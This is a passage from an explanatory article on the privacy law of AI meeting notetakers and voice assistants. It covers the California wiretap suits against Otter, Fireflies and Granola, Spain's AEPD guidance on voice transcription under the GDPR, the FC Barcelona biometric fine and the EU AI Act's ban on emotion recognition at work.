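- helping someone else do any of these things.

Section 632 separately prohibits using a device to record or eavesdrop on a *confidential* communication without everyone's consent.

Section 631 doesn't apply to the parties to a conversation. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own phone call and later played the tape to other people. The court held that he hadn't violated section 631, because each party to a call knows the other is listening. But in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), where a woman asked someone to listen in on a phone call with her ex-husband, the California Supreme Court held that the ex-husband could sue the listener. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an unannounced listener hear it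 live, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device".

Otter argues that it is like the tape recorder in *Rogers*, while the people suing it compare it to the listener in *Ribas*.

Each violation of CIPA can cost the greater of $5,000 or three times the victim's actual losses. Federal damages can reach the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day.

### What the plaintiffs say Otter did

On February 24, 2025, Brewer, who lives in California and had no Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting in which another participant was using Otter. He alleges that he had no reason to suspect that Otter, "as opposed to the Otter accountholder", would obtain and keep what he said or use it to train its software.

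That wording doesn't establish whether Brewer saw the bot. Even if he did, he can argue that letting a colleague have notes is different from letting Otter have the conversation itself. The supplier might agree to the first but not the second.

Much of Brewer's evidence comes from Otter's privacy policy. In the version he quotes, Otter says it trains its AI on "de-identified audio recordings" and on transcripts that may contain personal information. It asks for explicit permission before people review particular recordings, for example through a box users can tick when they rate a transcript. But the account holder ticks that box, not Brewer. He also objects that Otter doesn't explain how it de-identifies audio. Deleting the supplier's name from a file, for instance, would not remove it from a recording of Ana saying it aloud.

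Otter relies on the account holder to get everyone else's agreement. Its policy asks users to make sure they have "the necessary permissions" from co-workers, friends and other third parties before sharing their information.

The court combined Brewer's suit with three others as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the combined complaint. The plaintiffs allege that Otter also takes screenshots and makes voiceprints, which it uses to recognize speakers from one meeting to the next, and that it has no real deadline for deleting data. Otter keeps data for as long as the purposes in its policy require, and those purposes include training AI.

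Otter responded that it acted only for the account holder or host, so it was not an outsider intercepting the call, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). It also argued that the plaintiffs had not suffered an injury concrete enough for a federal court to hear the case.

### The August 2026 order

On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from the recording, transcription and retention of their private conversations without consent, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). A month earlier, another judge in the same district had dismissed *Thele v. Google* because the plaintiffs couldn't name anything Gemini had read. Brewer, by contrast, can point to a particular meeting that a notetaker transcribed.

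*Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* gives the most detailed account of which claims survived. O'Connell, who wrote it, runs a consultancy for wealth-management firms.

| Claim against Otter | Result |
|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Continues |
| Wiretapping under CIPA | Continues for every California plaintiff |
| Voiceprints under BIPA | Continues |
| Federal and California computer-access laws | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs alleged no loss of the kind these laws cover |
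| Invasion of privacy | Continues only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |

The judge let the plaintiffs amend most of the claims she dismissed. There appears to have been no further ruling by early December.

Plaintiffs who called their conversations "sensitive" without giving details lost their invasion of privacy claim. To show that a conversation was private, plaintiffs have to describe it in a court document that anyone can read. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) reports that the judge required similar detail to show that a communication was "confidential", the term used in section 632. Ben could meet this requirement more easily than the supplier, because "I was telling a clinic about my back" is specific enough.

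At this stage, Lee had to take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. She decided only that several of them would amount to a violation if proven, not whether Otter broke the law. Nobody has yet tested the allegations against evidence.

Some summaries of the Otter ruling overstate what the court decided. Clifford Chance writes that a court found that a notetaker "had acted as a third-party eavesdropper". O'Connell correctly notes that the order is not a verdict, but also writes that the court held that all-party consent laws apply to Otter's customers. No customer was a defendant, so the judge did not need to decide that. Baird Holm more accurately says that the ruling lets the plaintiffs proceed with their argument that Otter was an eavesdropper.

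Otter can still dispute much of the case, for example by producing evidence, if it has any, that it never trained on these plaintiffs' meetings or that they saw the bot and stayed. A case that gets past this stage can also fail later. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ended a call-recording suit against Papa John's and its call-center company by granting them summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026).

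### Why training matters

Training on the recording later would not change Ana's notes from Monday, but it would give Otter its own reason to have the conversation. That would make it harder for the company to claim that it was only Ana's tool. Baird Holm reports that Lee relied on the allegation that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models.

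California courts disagree about when a vendor counts as a third party. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes two approaches. Under the "extension" approach, a vendor that works only for its customer is an extension of that customer, like a tape recorder. Under the "capability" approach, a vendor is a third party if it *could* use the conversation for its own purposes.

The usual example of the extension approach is *Graham v. Noom* (2021). FullStory, a software company, recorded visitors' clicks and keystrokes on Noom's website so that Noom could replay them. The judge treated FullStory as an extension of Noom because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that FullStory itself used the data.

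The judge in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) rejected that reasoning, partly because section 631 already has a separate clause that punishes using the information. If a vendor violated the clause on listening only when it also used the conversation, the clause on use would be largely redundant. The court in *Ribas* also had not asked what the hidden listener meant to do with what he heard.

*Taylor v. ConverseNow* applied the capability approach to a voice AI. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave it her name, address and card details. She alleges that the voice belonged to ConverseNow, a separate company that had routed the call to its own servers. ConverseNow advertised that it processed "millions of live conversations each month" and that its system learned from them.

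In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston, who is also hearing *Delgado v. Meta*, refused to dismiss Taylor's case against ConverseNow. She adopted the capability approach, much as she later asked what Meta could do with Delgado's voice data. But Taylor had also alleged actual use, quoting ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, so she might well have passed the stricter test too. Illston explained that the ability to use a conversation is enough to make a vendor a third party under the first two clauses of section 631, but a vendor violates the third clause only if it actually uses what it learned.

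Illston also let Taylor's section 632 claim continue, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). A pizza order can plausibly be confidential, at least when it includes a card number.

The two approaches give different results when a vendor says it doesn't train on calls. Google said this about its call-center software in *Ambriz v. Google*, but the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Goodwin (2025). In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), which concerned calls to Capital One, a federal judge in Washington State noted no evidence that Amazon's software was *incapable* of using the data for something else.

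That standard is hard for a vendor to meet, because almost any company that can read a customer's recordings could train on them. Calling all of them eavesdroppers would make it risky to use cloud software for a phone call. The extension approach is too lenient, because the supplier can't see what Otter does after the meeting, and a company can change its training policy later, as Zoom's 2023 terms showed. A sensible middle position would be to ask whether the vendor has bound itself, through its contracts and the design of its systems, not to use the conversation, and to give little weight to a promise it could withdraw next month.

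This disagreement does little to help Otter for now. Otter says in its policy that it trains on recordings and transcripts, so the allegations could satisfy either approach.

The plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a newer case in a California state court, also relies on the defendant's own privacy policy. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report that she called a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's voice agent. She alleges that SoundHound transcribed the call, took her name and card details, and kept the information to improve its AI. She argues that SoundHound was more than the restaurant's tool, citing the company's statement in its policy that it uses conversations to improve its services.

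She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but she says it didn't mention SoundHound or training. If a court agrees, "this call may be recorded" would no longer cover everything a voice AI company does with the recording. There appears to have been no ruling yet.

Other vendors have won on narrower grounds. Keker, Van Nest & Peters (2025), which represented the phone company Dialpad, reports that a San Francisco court rejected a CIPA suit over Dialpad's AI transcription. The judge held that Dialpad was immune because it was a telephone provider and its AI was part of the service. Otter would find this harder to argue because it joins calls that Zoom or Google carries. Holland & Knight (2026) describes *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in which a judge dismissed a federal claim under an exception for what a communications company does in the ordinary course of its business.

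### Fireflies: no account, and no longer on the call

Fireflies also records and transcribes meetings, but the best-known suit against it is about voiceprints. The plaintiff in *Cruz v. Fireflies*, filed in Illinois in December 2025, took part in a meeting but had no Fireflies account. She relies on BIPA's requirement of a written release. Barnes & Thornburg reports that the plaintiffs in the Illinois cases blame the speaker-recognition feature.

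A company can put a release on its sign-up page, but Cruz never signed up. If Fireflies did make a voiceprint of her, it would have needed to get her release some other way before she spoke. The wiretap laws don't require a voiceprint, so someone in her position could also sue under CIPA if California law applied.

*Waninger v. Marathon* also involves Fireflies, though the company is not a defendant. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist at a New Jersey engineering firm, lost her job on February 3, 2025, in a remote meeting with three colleagues. Clifford Chance reports that Fireflies kept recording the meeting after she left. It then sent her a transcript that included what the others said once she was gone. One of them had hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man".

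In August 2026 Waninger sued her former employer for sex discrimination, alleging that her work was satisfactory and that she was dismissed because of her gender. The court has not decided whether her allegations are true.

Her case reverses the usual positions, because the people who might object to the capture are the colleagues, who apparently forgot that the notetaker was running or didn't expect Waninger to receive the rest. If the supplier leaves Monday's call early, Ana and her colleague might discuss how much more they would pay. A human secretary would know not to send that part to the supplier. A notetaker that emails everyone on the invitation would have to detect that the supplier had left and stop there, or ask Ana before sending anything.

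The software sent Waninger the transcript by mistake, regardless of whether she deserved to know what it contained. Her colleagues' words may prove discrimination, so it is hard to feel sorry for them, but the same mistake could send a manager's comments about one employee's illness to a coworker.

### *Chamberlain v. Granola*

Tarra Chamberlain of Florida sued Granola on July 30, 2026. She wants to represent people across the United States whose conversations Granola captured, with a separate group for California. Her complaint quotes Granola's marketing: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola has argued that visible bots change how people behave, particularly in interviews and client conversations.

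That is probably true, but it weakens Granola's position. People speak differently in front of a recorder because they don't want everything they say on record. If the supplier would have been more careful about discounts with a bot in the meeting, hiding the notetaker takes away that choice.

Granola does offer two notices, a message in the meeting chat and a small badge on the user's video. On the free and business plans, each user decides whether to turn them on. For Google Meet, the chat message requires a browser extension, and Ana would have to install a virtual camera and select it in her meeting app to show the badge. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can set up the notices for everyone.

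Even with the chat message on, the supplier would learn about Granola slightly late, because Granola posts the message after transcription has started and another participant has joined. Someone who dialed in by phone would see neither notice.

Chamberlain also objects that Granola trains its models on anonymized meeting data by default on its free and business plans, according to PPC Land's summary of her complaint. Each user has to opt out separately, and Granola says it can't remove particular data from a model, so opting out doesn't undo earlier training. The supplier can't opt out at all without an account. Granola prohibits the outside AI companies it works with from training on its customers' data, but that ban doesn't cover Granola's own models.

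Not storing audio may not help Granola much under section 631, which covers learning what people say while the communication is in transit. O'Connell points out that a notetaker could violate it without saving a recording. Deleting the audio would still protect the speaker, since nobody could later steal a recording of their voice from Granola.

The federal claim is more doubtful. The Granola user consented, and one party's consent is normally enough. Chamberlain therefore relies on the exception for recordings made for a criminal or tortious purpose, arguing that Granola's violations of CIPA and other laws count as such a purpose. Barnes & Thornburg is skeptical because the Ninth Circuit requires a purpose separate from the recording. Otherwise, any recording that broke a state's all-party rule would also break federal law, and Congress's choice of one-party consent would mean little in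 those states.

Training might be a separate purpose, since a company can record a meeting without training a model. But the plaintiffs would still have to show that training on the conversation was itself a crime or tort. Lee found a theory of this kind plausible in the Otter case, one day after Barnes & Thornburg published its analysis. Her ruling came from the same court that is hearing Granola's case, but it doesn't bind the judge there.

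Because Chamberlain lives in Florida, the federal claim matters more to her than to Brewer. Without it, she would have to rely mainly on California law and would find it much harder to represent people nationwide. Granola had not answered the allegations in court when PPC Land reported on the suit, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

### Leaving consent to the customer

Like Otter, Granola says that customers "remain responsible" for determining what notice or consent they need. The companies can reasonably argue that Ana knows who is coming to the meeting and where they are, and can ask for their consent in one sentence. Otter has no relationship with the supplier and may not know that they are in Los Angeles.

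But Ana can only pass on what she knows. To get meaningful agreement to training, she would have to explain that Otter uses transcripts to improve its AI, de-identifies the audio by a method it doesn't describe, and sets no fixed date for deletion. Few people would open a negotiation with that explanation. According to ZwillGen, the plaintiffs object that the instruction to get permission is buried in a policy few participants ever see.

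If Ana forgets, Otter has recorded the supplier with only her permission. The clause in Otter's policy might help it blame Ana, but it doesn't give Otter the supplier's consent. Ana's employer could be liable too, because section 631 also covers anyone who helps or employs an eavesdropper. O'Connell advises firms to give their staff a standard statement that names the tool and offers participants a real chance to decline.

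ZwillGen advises the vendors either to get consent themselves or to design the product so that nobody can use it without consent. This is not technically difficult. Brewer cites a rival, Read AI, that lets any participant stop the recording, including people who don't use the product. Otter could have its bot wait until everyone clicked to agree, as Teams can for its own recordings. To do the same, Granola would have to give up the feature it advertises most.

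### Is a notetaker just a better notebook?

People have long taken handwritten notes in meetings without asking permission. Some people can't write and listen at once because they have a disability or are running the meeting. A transcript lets Ana concentrate on the supplier and settles who agreed to pay for delivery. It can also protect the weaker party, as Waninger hopes hers will.

These are good reasons to have notetakers, and an outright ban would hurt people who depend on them. The comparison with a notebook is weaker. Ana's handwritten notes would contain what she thought mattered, and the supplier could say she had misheard, whereas a transcript contains everything, including a remark about a rival's finances that the supplier regretted a second later. For this reason, California's Section 632 requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation with a device, but Ana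 may write down as much of it as she can.

A secretary is a closer comparison, since a notetaker does the writing for Ana. If she brought a secretary to the meeting, the supplier would see them and could ask them to stop taking notes. Otter's bot is roughly like this, but Granola is more like a secretary listening out of sight.

Neither comparison covers training. The company that made Ana's notebook doesn't get a copy of what she writes in it, and a secretary who used the minutes to build their own business would probably be fired. Otter could argue that training on real meetings makes its transcripts more accurate, including for people with disabilities who rely on them. That is a reason to collect recordings from people who agree, as Meta did when it paid thousands of participants for Seamless Interaction, but it doesn't justify using Brewer's without his knowledge.

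Ana could get nearly all the benefits from a notetaker that ran entirely on her laptop, announced itself and sent nothing to the company that made it. That company would have a strong defense under section 631, even in a court that uses the capability approach, because it would never receive the conversation. Ana would still need to ask the supplier before recording anything confidential, because section 632 applies to participants in a conversation as well as to outsiders.

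## Spain's guidance on voice transcription: European principles applied

Ana's employer is in France, so the GDPR applies to Monday's meeting wherever the supplier joins from. The American wiretap cases depend mostly on who agreed to the recording. Under the GDPR, the employer must justify everything it does with the recording, and consent is only one of six grounds it can use.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applied these rules to transcription in two posts in 2026. *AI voice transcription*, published in January, covers when a voice is personal data and what can justify using it. *AI Voice Transcription (II)*, published on April 20 according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, covers responsibility, errors and people's rights. Neither post is binding, and Ana would normally complain to the French regulator, but both authorities enforce the same regulation.

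### Who answers for the transcript

Under the AEPD's guidance, an organization that decides to transcribe its meetings with AI is the controller, whether it built the tool or bought it. If Otter's transcript misquotes the supplier, Ana's employer can't just refer the supplier to Otter. Before choosing a vendor, the employer has to find out what else the vendor does with voices and transcripts, how long it keeps them, and where, and it has to keep checking for as long as it uses the tool.

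The vendor is normally a processor. But if it retrains its models on the recordings for its own purposes, the AEPD considers it a controller too, and it needs its own legal basis. Training causes similar trouble for Otter in California, where it makes the company look less like its customer's tool. In Europe, a vendor that trains on the supplier's voice must explain this to the supplier and answer their requests directly. Participants should also know before they speak that, according to the AEPD, retraining commonly involves people listening to recordings and transcribing them.

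The Spanish posts are about organizations that choose a tool, but Ana might install Granola without asking anyone. Her employer would probably still be responsible because she is taking notes for work, and a regulator could ask why the employer had never told staff which notetakers they may use.

### When a voice becomes biometric data

The AEPD generally considers a voice personal data because people who know the speaker or have a sample of their speech may recognize it. It doesn't treat every recording as biometric, but it tells organizations to check whether a transcription tool does more than transcribe, such as identifying people biometrically or inferring their emotions, beliefs or health.

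Under this approach, a transcript involves biometric identification if it identifies the supplier by matching their voice with a stored profile, but not if it takes their name from their login. This distinction fits the GDPR's definition of biometric data better than the EDPB's remark that voice data is inherently biometric.

The AEPD also accepts that the GDPR stops applying to a voice if someone alters it at the source so that nobody can identify the speaker. Inside Privacy points out that the AEPD doesn't explain how to do this. In the VoicePrivacy competitions, even the best methods of altering voices revealed something about the speaker. The exemption covers only the voice, not the words or metadata such as a phone number.

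### Notice that lasts as long as the recording

The AEPD requires the controller to tell participants before the meeting that the tool will be in use, whether anyone will use their data for another purpose, and whether outsiders may listen. The controller must also explain the risks, how long it will keep the recording and the transcript, and how participants can access or correct their data.

People must be able to tell that the recording is still running, for example from an on-screen notice, a light or a periodic tone, so one announcement at the start isn't enough. Meet's pencil icon works for anyone looking at the screen, but a supplier who dials in by phone needs the tone. Even when Ana turns on Granola's chat message, it would not meet this requirement, because it appears only once, after transcription has started. The badge on her video is better because it stays visible.

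### Consent for one session at a time

Many meeting tools display a notice that anyone who joins consents to the recording. In case PS/00342/2023, the AEPD decided that joining after such a warning isn't enough to establish consent. Someone who clicks "Join" may only want to attend the meeting.

In another case, AEPD file PS/00033/2023, a complainant alleged that someone had recorded personal conversations without consent to use them for promotion. The party who made the recordings argued on appeal that Zoom had informed the participants and that they had consented by entering the session. Participants can learn from a standard notice that the host may share a recording, but not that this particular host wants to use it as publicity.

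A meeting with such a notice can still be legal if Ana's employer relies on a different legal basis. The notice can then inform people, but it can't count as their consent.

Where an employer does rely on consent, the AEPD says the consent covers one recording and ends with the session. Ana therefore needs to ask the supplier again for each meeting, even if she has set an Otter bot to join every meeting in her calendar. The software must also stop capturing automatically when the meeting ends.

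If consent expires when the call ends, as the rule literally says, it is unclear what allows the employer to keep the transcript. The AEPD probably means only that consent to capture expires, because it also expects controllers to state how long they will keep the recording and transcript. On this reading, participants would also have to agree to retention for a stated purpose and period.

The rule is also stricter than the text of the GDPR, which requires consent to be specific but sets no expiry date. Two people who speak every Friday might reasonably prefer to agree once, and they will probably stop reading a prompt they see every week. But the topic and participants often change, and someone who agreed to a transcript of a call about delivery dates may not want one of next week's call about layoffs. A short reminder with an easy way to refuse would suit the Friday callers, while a group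 with new members should get the full consent request.

### Asking for a copy, and correcting "Hitler"

The supplier can ask Ana's employer for a copy of their personal data, including what they said in the meeting. The AEPD doesn't accept the presence of Ana and her colleague in the recording as a general reason to refuse, because the employer can blur their faces or otherwise conceal them.

The supplier's words would often be meaningless without everyone else's, as "Yes, we can do that" would be without Ana's question. The AEPD recognizes that other people's questions and comments may be necessary context, so the employer may have to include some of them while protecting the speakers. The employer could give the supplier the exchange about delivery and leave out what the two colleagues said about another customer while the supplier was off the call.

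The right to a copy matters partly because transcripts contain errors. In the AEPD's example, software transcribes the surname "Schindler" as "Hitler". The AEPD regards this as more than a technical fault because the transcript attributes the words to a particular person. The employer has to correct such errors without undue delay, and since it knows that transcription software makes them, it can't wait for a complaint. It should warn people about possible errors, have someone check the text and give participants a simple way to report mistakes.

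By default, Meet shares AI notes only with the host's colleagues, which makes this harder. Ana could largely solve the problem by sending the notes to the supplier the same afternoon. If the supplier offered a 15% discount and the transcript shows 50%, the supplier can have it corrected. The right to correction won't help a supplier who did say 50% and regrets it, because the transcript is accurate.

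### Why consent rarely works between employer and employee

Ana's colleague has less freedom than the supplier to object to the transcript. The employer pays their salary and decides on promotions, so they may agree only to avoid seeming difficult. The AEPD accepts that consent can suit some professional relationships, but says organizations must consider whether an employee's consent is free. It raises the same concern about people dealing with public authorities.

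An employer also misleads its staff if it asks for their consent when it has already decided to transcribe every meeting regardless. They would think they could withdraw that consent.

For ordinary minutes, the usual alternative is legitimate interests. The employer would have to go through three steps:

1. It identifies a real interest, such as an accurate record of what Ana and the supplier agreed.
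2. It checks that it needs a transcript for this. If one person could easily write down the three decisions the meeting produced, it may not.
3. It weighs that interest against the effects on the people recorded, including what they expect and whether the transcript could harm them.

The colleague would then have a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation. If they objected because they have a stammer and dread seeing it in print, the employer would have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue. Relying on legitimate interests also doesn't let the employer reuse the transcript for any purpose it likes. A transcript made to record a price, for example, is a poor basis for judging how often the colleague interrupted people.

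The right basis depends on what the employer wants to do:

| Use of the meeting | Likely legal basis | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Produce minutes | Legitimate interests | Whether notes by hand would do, and how the employer uses the transcript |
| Recognize staff by their voices | Explicit consent | Whether staff who refuse can take part just as easily |
| Train the vendor's model | A separate basis that the vendor must establish | Whether the employer may share the data and has told participants |
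| Infer a colleague's mood from their voice | None in ordinary cases, because the EU's AI Act bans it | Whether a medical or safety exception applies |

National law may still require consent for the recording itself. French criminal law, for example, prohibits recording private or confidential speech without the speaker's consent. It presumes consent if the recording is open and the speaker could have objected but didn't. Staying in the meeting may therefore help Ana's employer in a French criminal case, even though it isn't valid consent under the GDPR.

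A contract can also justify processing, but it covers less than companies might like. Kyutai, the French research lab behind the Moshi speech model, relied on contract in its 2024 notice for the voice demo. That is reasonable for someone who opens the demo to talk to Moshi, because Moshi can't answer without processing their speech. But, like Google's contract with Ana, it wouldn't cover someone talking in the background. The supplier has no contract with Otter. They may have one with Ana's employer, but the two companies can fulfil it without a transcript.

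Under the GDPR, public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so transcription normally has to be necessary for a task the law gives them. Inside Privacy reports that Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, has issued separate guidance on AI transcription in the public sector.

The public sector needs separate treatment. For example, parents interviewed by a social worker in Malmö about financial support could hardly feel free to refuse a transcript when the social worker helps decide whether they get the money. The authority would have to show that transcribing the interview is necessary for its work, and tell the parents if the vendor's staff might listen.

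### Seven tests for the assistant in the kitchen

The EDPB had already explained how these principles apply to speech in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants. It identified four common purposes for which assistants use personal data: carrying out requests, improving the model, identifying people by voice, and profiling them for personalized content or advertising. The Board was writing about assistants with wake words, but a provider could use data from a live session such as Ana's for all four purposes. The provider is the controller in her session, since she is only trying to fix a tap at home.

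Each purpose needs its own legal basis. The provider could rely on its contract with Ana to answer her, and train on her recordings only if she opted in. Her consent would be invalid if starting the session also turned on training, because the AEPD says a service can't activate consent by default.

Purpose limitation means that the provider can't collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Suppose the transcript contains Ben's remark about his back. The provider would comply if it used the transcript only to answer Ana, but not if it also let its advertising system use the transcript to show her mattress advertisements.

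To satisfy data minimization, Ana's phone could crop the picture to the tap and filter out Ben's voice before sending anything. Streaming video of the whole kitchen would not meet this principle, because the provider doesn't need it to identify a washer. The AEPD also wants companies to limit metadata. A provider needs Ana's IP address to send her an answer, but it doesn't have to store the address with her recording for a year.

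Some voice assistants kept data until the user deleted it, which the EDPB says violates the storage limitation principle. A provider would be much more likely to comply if it deleted the audio after answering and the transcript after a short fixed period.

For transparency, the AEPD's periodic tone would work better in the kitchen than anything on Ana's screen, because Ben can hear it with his back turned. The assistant could explain the tone by saying "I'm listening and watching" when the session starts, then use the tone afterwards. A notice only in the terms Ana accepted would not be transparent enough. The EDPB makes no exception for devices without screens and recommends that they give the required information by voice. It also objects to tying an assistant to an account that includes email or video streaming, because this gives users a long, complicated privacy policy to read.

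Security is difficult when anyone in the room can talk to the device. The EDPB notes that a password is no use if Ana has to say it aloud. An assistant would meet the security principle if it showed Ana's history only on her unlocked phone, rather than telling any visitor what she had asked last week. The Board also wants people to be able to exercise their data rights through simple voice commands, which makes security harder, because a guest shouldn't be able to delete Ana's history by asking.

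The assistant could prevent this by recognizing Ana's voice, but that requires a biometric template, a stored model of her voice for comparison. The EDPB's guidelines recommend an equivalent service for people who decline voice identification, so Ana could enter a code on her phone instead. They also recommend keeping the template on her device, so that someone who breaks into the provider's servers can't steal it. Teams would not meet that standard, because Microsoft stores employees' voice profiles centrally.

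The last requirement is a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis that a controller must complete before starting anything likely to put people at high risk. The EDPB thinks voice assistants very likely need one. A good assessment would measure how often test sessions pick up people like Ben, and compare the open microphone with a button that Ana holds down while she speaks. An assessment would be inadequate if it only described the open microphone, listed the encryption and rated every risk as low.

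### What FC Barcelona left out of its assessment

The football club FC Barcelona made much the same mistake when it updated its membership records in 2023. According to PPC Land, the club had about 143,000 members and told them the update was mandatory. Those who did it online scanned an identity document, then moved their heads in front of the camera, following arrows. Software converted the member's face and the photo on the document into lists of numbers and compared them. Members could also record five seconds of speech to create a voice profile.

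One member, who had expected an ordinary selfie, complained to the AEPD that the club had not asked for explicit consent to capture biometric data and that nobody could finish the online process without providing that data. Members could go to the club's offices instead, but the club didn't make that option prominent.

More than 100,000 members completed the process online, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. PPC Land reports that 72,187 online members accepted a voice profile, compared with 160 of the 12,249 who went in person. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that many people accepted because it was the next step on the screen. Ana's employer should be careful about treating a high acceptance rate as proof that staff want voice recognition.

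The AEPD fined the club €500,000 for violating Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires the impact assessment. The maximum fine was €10 million. The AEPD made the decision on December 18, 2025, according to Iusport, a Spanish sports law site, and published it in March 2026.

FC Barcelona had written an assessment, but the AEPD found it so defective that it didn't count as one. The club's list of the data involved included an "image (photograph)" but left out the biometric data it would compute from members' faces. The club also rated 14 of 17 kinds of risk as low and the other three as negligible.

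The club's reasoning about proportionality was circular because it took the face comparison as given and then asked whether the process was proportionate. It should first have asked whether it could check members' identities in a less intrusive way, such as in person. For the same reason, a provider can't justify continuous capture by pointing out that a full-duplex assistant needs an open microphone. It has to explain why Ana needs a full-duplex assistant to fix a tap, or at least why she shouldn't be able to choose a simpler one.

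The club argued that when it designed the process, the AEPD's guidance didn't treat biometric data as specially protected if an organization used it only to confirm someone's claimed identity. This was a fair point, and the AEPD dropped a separate charge under Article 9. But the duty to assess high-risk processing doesn't depend on Article 9. The club's own records also mentioned "biometric vectors", so it knew what kind of data it was handling.

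Asking members for consent didn't remove the duty either, as datenschutz notizen emphasizes. The duty also remained despite good security. The club's contractor encrypted the face data and deleted it after seven days, but that doesn't show that the club needed the data.

### Inferring emotions at work

Some uses of a voice are illegal no matter how carefully a company assesses them. The AEPD warns that the EU's AI Act may prohibit transcription services that detect emotions. Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. If a notetaker reported to Ana's manager that her colleague had sounded resentful on Monday, the colleague's consent would not make this legal.

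The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's, because it doesn't require that the data can identify anyone. Measurements of the colleague's pitch and pace could therefore qualify even if they matched thousands of other people. The dispute about voiceprints in Illinois would matter much less here.

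Software that detected resentment from the words of the transcript alone would probably fall outside the definition. This is odd, since the manager could receive the same message about the colleague whether or not the definition applied. The GDPR would still apply, and the employer would find it hard to explain why it needed software to assess someone's mood.

Outside work and education, companies can generally use emotion recognition, but Article 50 of the Act requires whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it. The Act scheduled this duty to start in August 2026. Ben's clinic could in principle use software that detects distress in callers' voices if it told the callers. If the software also rated how patient the receptionist sounded, the clinic would need a medical or safety reason to avoid the ban.

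The duty is less clear in Ana's kitchen. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so Ana would not have to tell Ben that her assistant was judging his mood. The provider would have to tell him only if it counted as the deployer of its own service.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU technology laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to PPC Land, the proposals circulating that month would have narrowed the definitions of specially protected data and created new exemptions for training AI. Either change could have weakened Ben's position, because narrower definitions would protect less of what a recording reveals about him and the exemptions would make it easier to train AI on the recording.

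The package has not changed the GDPR's definitions. EU governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and still have to reach agreement with the European Parliament, so Ana's employer has to follow the current GDPR. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act keeps the ban on inferring emotions at work and the duty to disclose emotion recognition.

One of the Commission's proposals for the GDPR would make it easier to use biometric data to confirm a person's identity, provided that person alone controls the data or the means of checking it. An assistant could then check Ana's voice against a template on her own phone without relying on explicit consent, but the exemption would not let the provider keep a template of Ben's voice.
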